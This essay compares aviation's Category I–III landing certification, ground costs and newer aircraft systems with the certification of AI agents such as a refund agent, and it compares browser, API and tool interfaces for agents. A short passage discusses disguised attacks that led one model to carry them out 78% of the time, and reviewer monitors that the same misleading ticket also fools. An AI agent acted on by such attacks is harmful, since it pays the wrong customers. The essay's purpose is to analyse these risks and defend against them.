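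Suppose the refund agent handles a million jobs, and in 1,000 of them the environment is outside its certified condition, perhaps because somebody has raised the spending limit. Without a monitor, all 1,000 count as harmful. A monitor that detects 99% of departures misses 10 of them and stops the other 990 jobs. If one stop in 100 goes wrong, that adds about 10 more harmful jobs, for a total of about 20. All the figures in the table are invented.

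| Agent | Monitor | Harmful jobs in certified condition | Allowance for departures | Upper limit per million jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 10 times better | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 times better | No | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Perfect | No | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Original | Yes | 10,000 | 20 | 10,020 |
| 100 times better | Yes | 100 | 20 | 120 |

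Making the original agent ten times better lowers the limit by 9,000 jobs. The next tenfold improvement lowers it by 900, and making the agent perfect after that lowers it by only another 100, because by then almost all the remaining risk comes from the environment. A monitor, by contrast, lowers the limit by only 9% for the original agent but by 89% for the agent that is 100 times better.

The bound gives the agent no credit for good judgement outside the certified condition, although a good agent might notice the changed spending limit and ask about it. The calculation can include such credit if there is evidence for it. ICAO gives pilots credit for surviving a lost signal because it has accident records to support the figure. It also allows for a Category I pilot noticing false guidance at decision height, but gives a Category III pilot no credit for this. A company could give its agent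 similar credit if it had tested the agent with the environment outside its certified condition.

### Can the method work for software agents?

The small probabilities in the landing case come from multiplying larger ones, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a transmitter sends a false signal once in 10,000 landings and its monitor is unable to detect false signals once in 10,000. If these faults are independent, they coincide once in 100 million landings. But if one transmitter fault in 100 also disables the monitor, perhaps through a shared power supply, they coincide about once in a million.

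ICAO warns that failures can share a cause, and for Category III it considers it generally essential to have an extra monitor under the approach path that is independent of the others. But independence can be hard to establish. The *GBAS CAT III L1 Safety Assessment Report*, on a satellite-based landing system, let individual elements meet a target of one in a billion because it treated their failures as independent, and it left confirming that independence to a later task.

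Software agents make this problem worse. A company might use a second copy of the same model to review its agent's refunds, but a ticket that misleads the agent will probably mislead the reviewer too. Faults in shared services can also harm many users at once. For satellite guidance, ICAO's *Amendment 85 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices* (2010) makes some requirements stricter because a degraded signal can affect several aircraft. A payment API that serves thousands of companies may need stricter requirements for the same reason.

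Attackers are a more basic difficulty, because an attacker who finds a flaw that ordinary tickets trigger once in a million jobs can trigger it in every ticket they send. The failure rate then depends on how many attackers there are and how hard they try, neither of which the certifier controls. Li and Zhao's model carried out 78% of a set of disguised attacks despite its training. If a refund agent were equally vulnerable and one ticket in 1,000 were such an attack, attacks alone would cause 780 failures per million jobs. At one ticket in ten, they would cause 78,000. A limit that holds for every possible request therefore protects better against attackers than a low failure rate on typical requests.

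The number of trials limits how low a failure rate testing can establish. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because an agent with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of passing all n trials, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small and falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

Showing that a failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and one in ten million takes 30 million. The Level 4 figure for false guidance would take six billion landings. The 100 successful landings the FAA required of airlines in 1971 could, on their own, only show that the failure rate was below about 3%. Engineers established aviation's much lower failure rates by testing parts whose failures were common enough to measure, then combining the results through an analysis of the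 design. Nobody has a comparable analysis that predicts how often a language model will pay the wrong customer, so the evidence that an agent meets its share of the target has to come mainly from trials.

Those trials go out of date when the model changes. A company that processes 1,000 refunds a day and replaces its model every 90 days gets 90,000 trials of each version. Even with no failures, these support a failure rate of only one in 30,000, and the company has that evidence only on the day it retires the model. It can test faster with invented tickets if they resemble the real ones. ICAO describes a similar problem with aircraft guidance. An ILS has fairly repeatable errors, so inspectors can measure its accuracy in a short flight and assume it stays the same. Satellite errors change over hours, so engineers have to rely more on analysis.

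ICAO lets assessors add up the operating hours of several identical systems that operate under similar conditions. This method suits agents better, because copies of one model version are more alike than any two transmitters. In a month, 1,000 companies of this size could together collect 30 million trials, but they could combine their results only if their tools, permissions and tickets were also similar. This is a practical argument for common environment standards. A refund limit enforced by ordinary software is easier to verify than the agent, because engineers can inspect the code and test the amounts on either side of the limit. It makes sense to place the strictest requirements on such controls and to require of the agent only a failure rate that trials can support.

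## What did joint certification cost aviation, and could better aircraft replace it?

A Category III runway can cost an airport more than $30 million, and most airports don't have one. The FAA's *Instrument Flight Procedures (IFP) Inventory Summary* (2026) lists 1,287 charts for ordinary ILS approaches at 793 American airports as of June 2026, but only 133 charts, at 68 airports, for approaches that cover both Category II and Category III. A chart usually covers one runway in one direction. Airliners can therefore land in the thickest fog at fewer than one in ten American airports with an ILS.

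### What the runway costs

St. John's airport in Newfoundland spent three years and 37.3 million Canadian dollars installing Category III systems at both ends of its main runway. According to the Government of Canada's *Category III Instrument Landing Systems Operational at St. John's International Airport* (2016), an estimated 700 more flights and 70,000 more passengers a year would avoid delays or cancellations. If the equipment lasts 20 years and the estimate holds, that is about $2,700 per flight, or $27 per passenger, before maintenance and interest. Fog could still disrupt the airport, and 50skyshades' *'Full confidence' in Cat 3 landing system after foggy Friday* describes a day when thick fog moved in after 8:30 in the morning and airlines cancelled flight after flight.

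The airport in Worcester, Massachusetts, is on a hill 1,000 feet above sea level. According to the trade magazine Airport Improvement, it has four times as many foggy days a year as Boston, a difference of 42 days. That works out to about 56 days against 14, though on many of those days the fog may be too thin or brief to need Category III. The airport's Category III project cost $32 million and took more than five years from the first plans to the first use in March 2018.

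Much of the work at Worcester was construction unrelated to radio beams. Builders doubled the number of towers for the approach lights, and some of the new towers had to stand in protected wetlands. A Category III airport normally needs a taxiway along the whole length of the runway, but Worcester built a shorter loop to save money and land. It may still have to build the full taxiway if traffic grows. The FAA then required 2,000 hours of testing, about 12 weeks of continuous running.

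Category II is cheaper. Rochester International Airport's *Instrument Landing System Complete* puts the Minnesota airport's upgrade at $6.2 million, including new approach lighting stations and an equipment shelter. In Madison, Wisconsin, a Category II system was the main part of a $9.6 million project, according to Midwest Flyer's *New Category II Approach For Dane County Regional Airport* (2013). An airport that already has most of the equipment can pay far less. Wilmington Air Park in Ohio reached Category III standard after buying a $250,000 set of antennas, the Wilmington News Journal reported. At every other American airport with a system of that class, the FAA owned, operated and maintained the system, so it carried the running costs.

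Airlines pay for duplicated equipment and stricter maintenance on the aircraft and for training the crews, but they seldom publish the amounts. Crews need regular practice because, as ICAO points out, thick fog is rare and skills fade without use.

Crews can practise automatic landings in good weather, but nobody is then keeping vehicles and other aircraft away from the ILS antennas. These can disturb the signal, and the autopilot may suddenly follow the disturbed signal close to the ground. ICAO expects the pilot to watch closely and be ready to take over. If the pilot asks for the antennas to be protected, the airport may have to slow down its other traffic.

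In real fog, that slowdown is unavoidable. If controllers normally leave four nautical miles between landing aircraft and increase the gap to six in fog, a runway's capacity at 140 knots falls from 35 landings an hour to 23. These figures are invented, but they show why a busy airport can have every Category III certificate and still cancel a third of its arrivals.

### Neither side gains alone

The FAA turned down Worcester's first request for Category III after comparing costs and benefits and finding too little demand. Andy Davis, the airport's director of aviation, called this a "chicken and egg situation", because the FAA wanted to see traffic before it would pay, but airlines would not come until the airport was reliable.

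The same problem arises between airports and airlines. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the runway costs an airport $30 million and that equipping the fleet costs an airline $20 million. If both invest, each gains $40 million from flights that fog would have stopped, so the airport comes out $10 million ahead and the airline $20 million ahead. If only one invests, it loses everything it spent. Each side should therefore invest only if it expects the other to.

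British European Airways had an easier decision than most airlines because it flew so often from foggy Heathrow that equipping its Tridents was worthwhile even if only a few airports were well equipped. At Worcester, public money broke the deadlock. The state's port authority, which owns the airport, offered to fund the system if the FAA would manage it, and federal grants covered part of the cost. JetBlue then added a route to New York, which Davis credited to the new equipment, and American Airlines planned one to Philadelphia. As an airport director, Davis had an interest in crediting the equipment, and two routes are limited evidence, but the airport did attract airlines.

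Another advantage of the ILS was that it could be adopted in stages, because the same beams serve every category. An airport could install a Category I system that most airliners could already use and improve it later, and an airline could start with ordinary receivers. Each step was worth its cost even if others had not finished upgrading. A new, incompatible landing system would have no first step that was worthwhile on its own.

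### Two attempts to replace the ILS

In 1978 ICAO chose the Microwave Landing System (MLS) to succeed the ILS. Its transmitters sweep narrow beams back and forth, and the aircraft calculates its angle from the time between sweeps. Buildings disturb these beams less than ILS signals, and aircraft can follow curved paths instead of one straight line.

American planners expected as many as 1,092 MLS sites by 1995, about 768 of them replacing existing ILSs and the other 324 new. But airlines with working ILS receivers had little to gain from MLS until many airports installed it, and airports with a working ILS had little to gain until many aircraft could use MLS. Satellite navigation then gave both a reason to keep waiting. The FAA stopped developing MLS in 1994. Heathrow was one of the few civil airports that put it into service, and the FAA's 2026 inventory lists no MLS approaches.

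Waiting for MLS also cost money. In 1982 the FAA decided to keep 81 old ILSs that ran on vacuum tubes, because it expected MLS, which never arrived, to replace them before newer equipment could pay for itself. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined the decision in 1983 and 1984 and concluded that replacing the old systems would save money.

The next candidate was the ground-based augmentation system (GBAS). A station at the airport has a precisely known position, so it can measure the errors in satellite signals and send corrections to approaching aircraft. One station can serve every runway at an airport, without the protected areas and longer gaps between landings that an ILS needs in fog.

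The FAA approved its first GBAS station in 2009. Seventeen years later, the FAA's inventory lists 15 GBAS approach charts at three airports. GBAS needs equipment on the ground and in the aircraft, as MLS did, and it competes with ILS, which both sides have already paid for.

The Category III version also took a long time to develop. The hard part is the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that delays satellite signals. During solar storms the delay can differ between the station and the aircraft, so the station's correction may be wrong for the aircraft. According to SESAR (2022), a European air traffic research programme, researchers first validated this version in normal conditions and later tested it against severe ionospheric disturbances and accidental radio interference.

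SESAR's review draws on an earlier business case for installing GBAS at 16 European airports. The review updated the costs of ground stations but left out the airlines' costs, and no maker of aircraft receivers took part. This is a serious gap because an airport's business case for GBAS depends on how many airlines will buy receivers.

### What a better aircraft is excused from

Regulators can also reward an airline for equipment that works without a new ground system. They do this through operational credit, which permits a better-equipped aircraft to land in worse visibility, to a lower decision height or with fewer ground facilities than a basic aircraft would need. ICAO bases the credit on how well the aircraft's systems perform with the available external infrastructure, so by definition it depends on both the aircraft and that infrastructure.

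An enhanced flight vision system, for example, uses a sensor in the aircraft's nose, often an infrared camera, that can see through some kinds of fog better than the pilot can. The picture appears on a head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot that also shows flight information. In ICAO's example, an approach that normally needs a runway visual range of 550 metres needs only 350 metres with this equipment.

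The aircraft can fly the approach in 200 metres less visibility, but few other requirements change. Its decision height stays the same, and it still needs approved guidance down to that height. The pilot may then use the picture to find the lights and continue, but typically has to see them directly from 100 feet. On a 3-degree slope that crosses the start of the runway at 50 feet, an aircraft at 100 feet is about 290 metres from the runway. With a visual range of 350 metres, the pilot should just be starting to see the runway's first lights.

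Some systems can show the pilot the lights all the way to the ground. For these systems, ICAO gives a minimum visibility of 300 metres, so that the pilot can steer by eye after touchdown if the sensor or display fails.

An aircraft can get credit for a head-up display that has no camera. In 1989 Alaska Airlines became the first airline to land a passenger jet by hand in Category III weather, using a display that guided the pilot to the runway. A display can also make up for missing lights. ICAO's example is a Category II landing on a runway without centre-line or touchdown-zone lights.

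Two systems together can earn more credit than either would alone. ICAO describes an aircraft with a head-up display and an automatic landing system, each of which qualified only as fail-passive. Together they qualified as fail-operational, because the pilot could use the display to finish the landing by hand if the automatic system failed. The combination qualified for a lower decision height and a shorter visual range.

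American regulators have built these trades into published approaches. The FAA's *Procedures for the Evaluation and Approval of Facilities* (2019) allows different levels of operation depending on the airline's and the runway's equipment. Special Authorization Category I approaches let crews with a head-up display descend to 150 feet instead of 200. Special Authorization Category II approaches allow descent to 100 feet on runways with fewer lights if the aircraft lands automatically or the pilot uses a head-up display.

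In June 2026 the FAA's inventory had 197 charts for these special approaches and 164 for ordinary Category II and III approaches. Stockton, California, bought a Special Authorization Category II system for $3.5 million to suit its cargo airlines, according to AviationPros' *2020 Airport Business Project of the Year* (2020). Rochester spent a little under twice as much on full Category II, although the two projects may have started with different equipment.

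Enhanced vision has also made aircraft depend on ground lighting in a new way. Old runway lamps give off heat, which an infrared camera can detect. LED lamps give off much less infrared light, and ICAO warns that many existing systems may not detect them. The FAA's *March 2026 EFVS Newsletter* (2026) told pilots that the agency had begun installing LEDs in approach lights and that this could affect infrared systems.

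An airport that changes its lamps may still meet every requirement for visible light, but the aircraft was relying on the lamps' heat, which the airport had never promised to provide. ICAO mentions putting a small heater in each lamp as a possible fix. The heater would also melt ice. Until airports do this, airlines have to keep track of which airports have changed their lamps.

### Satellite approaches without an ILS

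The biggest reduction in ground equipment came from satellite approaches called LPV (localizer performance with vertical guidance). They use the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which the FAA began operating in 2003. Ground stations across a continent measure errors in the GPS signals, and three satellites in high orbit relay the corrections to aircraft. An LPV approach looks much like an ILS approach to the pilot, but the airport needs no transmitter.

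By October 2008 the FAA had published 1,333 of these approaches, more than there were ILS approaches in the country, according to AIN's *WAAS approaches outnumber ILS* (2008). The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System* (2025) lists 4,210 at 2,033 airports, 1,271 of which have no ILS. It gives the lowest decision height as 200 feet, the same as for a Category I ILS approach. Snow on the ground can reflect and distort an ILS signal, but it doesn't affect WAAS.

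AVweb's *WAAS Approaches Outnumber ILS* gives the much lower cost as a main reason for the rapid spread. LPV also avoided much of the coordination problem. Once WAAS was working, an airport could be added without buying a landing system for it, and a receiver was useful wherever an aircraft flew, so neither the airport nor the aircraft's owner had to depend on the other to invest.

The airport still needed work. Surveyors have to measure each runway and the ground before it, and the FAA flies each new approach with special sensors before publishing it, according to AOPA's *FAA marks GPS approach milestone*. An initial screening found about 5,200 runways that might qualify. The lowest decision heights also require a paved runway, precision markings, lights and a zone free of obstacles, according to *Flying* magazine. The FAA had hoped to add 500 approaches a year, but from 2008 to 2025 it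 averaged about 170.

Airlines have been slower than private owners to equip their aircraft with WAAS. *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) reports more than 179,000 aircraft with WAAS worldwide, but in the United States the main airliner that can use it is the Airbus A220, flown by Delta and JetBlue. Most airliners land at airports that already have an ILS, so airlines have less to gain from WAAS. Only 1,178 of the FAA's 4,184 LPV approaches were for runways with an ILS, according to the agency's *SatNavNews* (2025). The other 3,000 or so mostly help smaller aircraft at smaller airports.

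A shared signal can also fail everywhere at once. During a solar storm in January 2026, aircraft across the continental United States and Alaska lost WAAS precision approach service. On 21 January, WAAS's storm detector shut off vertical guidance over its whole service area, although horizontal guidance continued. An ILS failure normally affects one runway. Lawrence gives this as one reason for keeping the ILS at airline airports, along with the risk of jammed or faked GPS signals.

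### An aircraft that lands itself in an emergency

Emergency autoland goes further than any of these systems, because it can land a small aircraft without a pilot's help. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, introduced its Autoland in 2019, and the FAA approved it for three aircraft models the next year. A passenger can start it with a red button, or it can start automatically if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot seems unable to fly. It chooses an airport, flies there, reports its actions to air traffic control and lands, using satellite positions and stored data instead of an ILS.

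Autoland's first real use came on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. It flew the plane to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed it.

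Autoland wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. Both pilots were awake and could have switched the system off. But the aircraft was in cloud over mountains with ice forming, and nobody knew why the cabin pressure had failed, so they chose to leave Autoland on and watch it, ready to take over if it went wrong. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reported an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control.

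More than 1,700 aircraft now carry the system. The Colorado landing shows that it can work in a real emergency, but one success in one attempt shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 95%. Garmin's test flights provide more evidence. Still, Autoland has an easier standard to meet than an airliner does. If the pilot is unconscious, a system that fails one time in 100 is far better than nothing. If an airline landed passengers in fog with the same failure rate, and each failure killed someone, its fatal accident rate would be 100,000 times the accepted limit.

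### What stayed on the ground, and who paid

| Equipment in the aircraft | What it can replace | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Head-up display | Some runway lights | Guidance to the runway and enough visibility to steer after landing |
| Enhanced flight vision | Part of the required visibility | Approved guidance and lights the sensor can detect |
| LPV receiver | A Category I ILS | Satellites, corrections, a surveyed runway, and lights and markings for the lowest limits |
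| Emergency autoland | The pilot and the ILS, in an emergency | Satellites, accurate stored data and a clear runway |

Better aircraft have made an ILS unnecessary at many small airports, but they have not replaced the ground equipment for routine Category III landings. LPV guides aircraft only down to 200 feet, enhanced vision still needs some visibility, and emergency autoland is not for routine use. GBAS could replace the Category III ILS, but it also needs a ground station.

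Some of the remaining structure is easy to overlook because it isn't at the airport. An LPV approach depends on a survey made months or years earlier, a database that needs regular updates, and corrections from a network the pilot never sees. A mistake in any of these could mislead every aircraft that uses the approach.

The cost has also shifted toward aircraft owners and airlines. Public bodies and airports paid for most of the Category III ground equipment. At St. John's, the airport, the province and the federal government split the bill, and Rochester International Airport's *RST Upgrades Its All-Weather Capabilities* lists federal, state and local money for its Category II system. With LPV, the FAA pays for the shared signal and aircraft owners buy their own receivers. Head-up displays and enhanced vision put more of the cost on the airlines that want to land in fog, which is arguably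 fairer than making a small airport pay for equipment that few visiting aircraft can use.

Taxpayers have not yet saved as much as they might have. Lawrence says the FAA wants to remove Category I ILSs from small airports where most aircraft can fly LPV approaches, but it paused the talks with industry it began in 2024. The plan is approved to receive its first funding in the 2028 financial year, and the FAA intends to ask for public comments before it starts a removal program. Until then it has to maintain both systems.

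## Do agents work better through interfaces made for machines?

Most business software has nothing like an ILS. Its screens were designed for people, and an agent has to use them unless somebody pays to build another interface. Experiments from 2026 had mixed results. Agents with unrestricted access to a complete API completed about as many tasks as they did in a browser, at much lower cost, but they did far worse with a ready-made list of tools that lacked what the task needed.

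### One refund through five interfaces

Suppose a company charged a customer $40 twice, on 3 March and 4 March, and its refund agent has to refund the second charge.

| Interface | What the agent receives | What the agent sends |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A picture of the account page | A click at a point, such as 912 pixels across and 448 down |
| Page code | The text from which the browser draws the page, including hidden parts | A click on one element in the code |
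| Accessibility tree | An outline of the page's text, fields and buttons, which browsers produce for blind people's screen readers | A click on one item in the outline, such as button 57 |
| Typed API | A list of charges, each with an ID, a date and an amount | A refund request with the charge's ID and the amount in cents |
| Tool description | Each tool's name, purpose and inputs | The refund tool's name and the charge's ID |

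An agent working from a screenshot may misread a date or click the wrong one of two identical buttons. The screenshot also goes out of date. If a banner loads afterwards and pushes the rows down, a click meant for the second charge can land on the first. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists other things that can change what a click does, including timing, the window layout and hidden state in the application. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent sees separate screenshots while a person watches continuously, so the agent can miss a notice that appears only briefly. An agent that missed a "refund issued" notice might press the refund button again.

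Page code can be expensive to read. Lù and colleagues note that it can exceed a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and providers charge for. At $2 per million tokens, an agent that reads that much at each of 20 steps spends about $40, as much as the refund. An accessibility tree is usually much shorter, but its quality depends on how carefully developers labelled the page. Both buttons may be named "Refund", and a button built from a plain box and a script may not appear as a button.

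An API request identifies the charge by its ID, so items moving on a page can't redirect it to a different charge. A typed API also specifies what kind of value each input takes, and rejects a word where a number belongs. It still accepts the ID of the wrong charge, though, and it accepts wrong amounts. If the agent enters 40 instead of 4,000 for a $40 refund, the customer gets 40 cents.

The result can also be ambiguous. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to act as another user on ServiceNow, a platform for IT support desks. The server returned the standard success code, but nothing changed, because the feature also depended on browser cookies. An agent using the browser succeeded in two clicks.

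A tool's description omits the technical details, which the software behind the tool handles. The agent has to choose the right tool, and there may not be one. If the only refund tool refunds a customer's whole order, the agent can't use it to refund just one of two charges.

### The first comparisons

SWE-agent, a 2024 system for programming tasks, gave a language model a computer interface redesigned for it. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made the agent significantly better at finding its way around a project's files, editing code and running tests.

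The same year, *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. Agents that used only APIs did better than agents that used only a browser. An agent that could use both completed 38.9% of the tasks, more than 24 percentage points above browsing alone.

Part of that gap arose because models at the time handled web pages badly. A later OpenAI agent that used only the screen, mouse and keyboard reached 58.1% on WebArena, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to how much a machine-readable interface helps current models.

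### The same model, different interfaces

Bechard and colleagues gave four models the same 729 office tasks on three business platforms. Each model worked in three ways:

- The browser agent read accessibility trees and screenshots, then clicked and typed.
- The terminal agent wrote commands and short programs that called the platform's API directly.
- The tool agent chose from a published list of tools, which it reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools.

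The table gives the share of tasks each completed and the average cost per task.

| Model | Tool list | Browser | Terminal and API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

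For three of the four models, scores with the browser and the terminal were within about a point of each other. The browser cost two to eight times as much, mainly because the model had to read long page outlines and pictures at every step. All four models scored higher with the terminal on ServiceNow and higher with the browser on GitLab, a platform for software projects, though some of the margins were tiny.

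The tool agents did much worse, and one order for an iPad shows why. The tool agent found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket instead. The browser agent got lost in a page embedded in another. The terminal agent sent badly formatted requests and tried addresses that didn't exist, but corrected itself and placed the order.

An agent that costs less per attempt can cost more per completed task. With Sonnet, the tool agent cost slightly less per attempt than the terminal agent, but dividing by the success rates gives about $1.55 per completed task for the tool agent and $0.77 for the terminal agent.

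*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the terminal's good results. It tested agents on 440 tasks, such as editing slides or renaming audio tracks, in 18 desktop programs. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen but only 24.3% through commands. The corresponding figures were 55.9% and 24.3% for Opus 4.7, and 49.1% and 25.2% for Sonnet 4.6. The best agent using commands, which ran on the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%.

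These agents, however, could use only a fixed set of commands for each program. They could not write their own code to change a file, so they were closer to Bechard's tool agents than to the terminal agents. The commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the graders checked. After the researchers added missing commands, the best agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used the graders' requirements to decide what to add, so 69.3% is an upper limit on what better coverage could achieve, not a score to expect from an ordinary product.

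The two groups of agents also failed differently. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failures of the best agent on each route. On the command route, 94% came from commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. On the screen route, 61% came from getting a procedure wrong, such as skipping a confirmation, and 39% from not finding the right control. Commands also left out help that goes unnoticed on the screen. For example, a program may fill in a default name for a new object on screen, but an agent using commands has to know what that name should be.

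*A Decade in a Day* (2026) proposes generating the missing commands from existing software. Its method produces small, verified operations, separate commands for reading the current state, and error messages the agent can act on.

An agent may lose very little accuracy by using a screen instead of text commands if both offer the same operations. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built software for four visual tasks, including finding a way through a 3D building and marking moving objects in a video. They gave the same Gemini Flash model the same operations, either as buttons on a screen or as text commands. Its scores with the two interfaces were within four points of each other on every task, and it scored higher with the screen on two. But Aggarwal and Welleck built those screens for an agent to use, and ordinary business software may be much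 harder to operate.

Even the wording of an interface can matter. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) tested six models on simulated housework, shopping and science tasks, offering identical actions either as MCP tools or as typed commands. Models scored higher with commands in 10 of the 18 comparisons and with tools in 8. Qwen3-14B, a small model, completed 56.7% of the housework tasks with commands and 20.1% with tools, but it did better at shopping with tools. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model at housework and science, scores with the two interfaces were within four points of each other on every set of tasks.

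Most differences began when the agent chose a different action, not when it wrote the same action in the wrong format. A company that rewrites its tool descriptions may therefore change what its agent does, even if every permission stays the same. Anyone who certified the agent with the old descriptions would have reason to test it again with the new ones.

### Long tool lists and unused tools

Bechard and colleagues' results only partly support the common objection that a long list of tools confuses the model. Agents completed at most 18.5% of the ServiceNow tasks with a list of 83 tools, but 45% to 49% of the GitLab tasks with 81. Their results came closest to the other agents' on ERPNext, a business management platform, where they had just seven general tools that could create, read, change or delete any kind of record.

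The length of a list therefore matters less than what its tools can do. When the researchers replaced the specialised tools with one general tool that could call the API, most of the gap disappeared. They tested the published lists unchanged, and a more complete list might get better results.

The model has to read its list of tools, so a long list uses more tokens. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that giving web agents tools generally increased their token use, most of all for an agent with an extremely large API library. Searching the library and trying unhelpful tools could also add steps.

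Agents also leave useful tools unused. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), agents could use both the screen and MCP tools. About a quarter of the tasks had no suitable tool. On the rest, a reasoning model used one in fewer than one task in four. Nearly every task in the media player VLC had a suitable tool, but neither of the models tested ever called one there.

On 330 ServiceNow tasks, Sonnet's terminal agent solved 55 that its browser agent did not, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent did not. Always picking the better interface for each task would have completed 89.1% of them. But when Bechard and colleagues gave Sonnet both interfaces, it made 82% of its calls through the browser and completed 72.1% of the tasks, slightly less than with either interface alone. Opus chose better and completed 83.0%, a few points more than with either one alone.

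### Redesigning the screen

A company can also keep one interface and make its screens easier for agents. Liu and colleagues started from ten well-known usability rules that Jakob Nielsen wrote for human users, and added four for agents:

1. Show every important state so that it is visible in a still picture.
2. Keep layouts and controls consistent.
3. Provide a visible control for each step forward, back or out of an error.
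4. Offer short procedures that an agent can follow, instead of long help pages.

In one example, users had to drag an image to rotate it on the original page, and the revised page had buttons for this. With all four rules in place, an agent built on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 59% of the time, up from 13%, and took about half as long. The success rate rose from 12% to 54% for OpenCUA-7B, a small model trained for computer use, and from 21% to 61% for Agent-S3, which combines a planning model with another that locates things on the screen.

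These gains are large, but the researchers chose tasks that depended on the parts of the page they had changed, so gains across a whole application would probably be smaller. Single rules also helped less than all four together. Consistent layouts alone raised OpenCUA from 13% to 23%, and its average time went up. People who compared screenshots of the old and new pages mostly rated them equal, but they did not carry out the tasks, so this is weak evidence that the new pages are as easy to use.

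*A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) studied which part of a page matters to an agent by building 60 common components, such as menus and date pickers, in plain web code and in eight popular libraries. Agents succeeded 91% of the time with the plain versions and 68% to 87% of the time with the library versions. The library versions could look fine to a person even when their code hid the available choices until someone clicked, or didn't record whether a control was on or off.

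In a separate series of repairs, correcting the names and roles of controls raised the success rate from 43% to 67%. Making the choices and current state available as well raised it to 90%. Colours and themes hardly mattered. Agents that read the page's code completed 99.5% of tasks across 16 visual themes, the same as with the original appearance.

Gao turned these findings into Affora, a set of components and design rules, and tried it on software that other people had written.

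| Software and type of task | Before Affora | After Affora |
|---|---|---|
| shadcn-admin, menu labels that don't suggest their contents | 16 of 71 (23%) | 46 of 72 (64%) |
| shadcn-admin, predictable menu labels | 70 of 89 (79%) | 66 of 89 (74%) |
| MUI dashboard, all tasks | 95 of 120 (79%) | 97 of 120 (81%) |
| Atomic CRM, all tasks | 71 of 98 (72%) | 70 of 99 (71%) |
| WebShop, original rules | 9 of 117 (8%) | 9 of 117 (8%) |
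| WebShop, with one more rule | 9 of 117 (8%) | 80 of 117 (68%) |

The redesign helped where a page had a fault that the rules covered, and did little elsewhere. The clearest case is WebShop, a simulated online shop whose option buttons were hidden in a way that Affora's rules didn't mention. Applying all the rules changed nothing, but when Gao wrote a new rule for that fault, the success rate rose by about 61 percentage points. Before that, agents failed more than nine times in ten, yet a certifier using the original rules could have passed the page.

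In another of Gao's tests, giving agents a text file of instructions worked as well as redesigning the pages and took much less work. Agents completed 46 of 60 tasks on the original pages, all 60 on the redesigned pages, and all 60 on the original pages with the instructions. Adding only the standard labels for screen readers did not help, as agents then completed 45. Gao tested small and mid-sized models, and stronger ones might gain less because they make fewer of these mistakes.

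### A separate web for agents?

Lù and colleagues want websites to go further and offer an agentic web interface, meaning one designed for agents. They argue that agents should not have to use pages designed for people or APIs designed for programmers. They also say that every research group now invents its own workarounds, which may stop working when a site changes its code.

They propose six principles. The interface should follow a common standard, keep people in control, be safe, and give the agent only the information it needs. It should also be cheap for the website to run and easy for developers to maintain.

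A common standard would make the same action work the same way everywhere. MCP standardises how an agent sends a request, but each service still defines its own actions and inputs. In an example from Lù and colleagues, a GitHub tool needs the project's owner and name to read a file, while a GitLab tool needs a project number. They also want the interface to keep track of what the agent is doing. An agent that has found a list of white shoes could then ask the site to sort that list by price, without requesting the whole list again.

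Lù and colleagues suggest several ways to control agents. A user could pause the agent and change its task. The site could ask the user to confirm before the agent deletes an account, hide card details from the agent, and queue agents when too many arrive, so that they don't slow the site down for people. The queue gives website owners their own reason to adopt the interface. But Lù and colleagues deliberately offer no prototype, so nobody can yet measure how well the interface would work or what it would cost.

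Wang and colleagues make a similar case for software in general. They want developers to build programs from small operations that an agent can call, each with stated inputs, results, side effects and ways of failing. They also want retries to be safe. For example, if a refund request carries a unique number, the server can recognise a repeat and avoid paying twice. People would use screens mostly to supervise agents and handle exceptions.

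The main argument for having agents and staff share an interface is that it helps staff supervise the agents. Gao argues that agents may act too quickly for people to follow each step, so people need to see what has changed, what has failed and what they can still undo. If an agent works through a channel that staff never open, they may not see its mistakes. A separate interface for agents can also become outdated. For example, the refund page that staff use might show a new fraud warning that nobody added to the agent's version.

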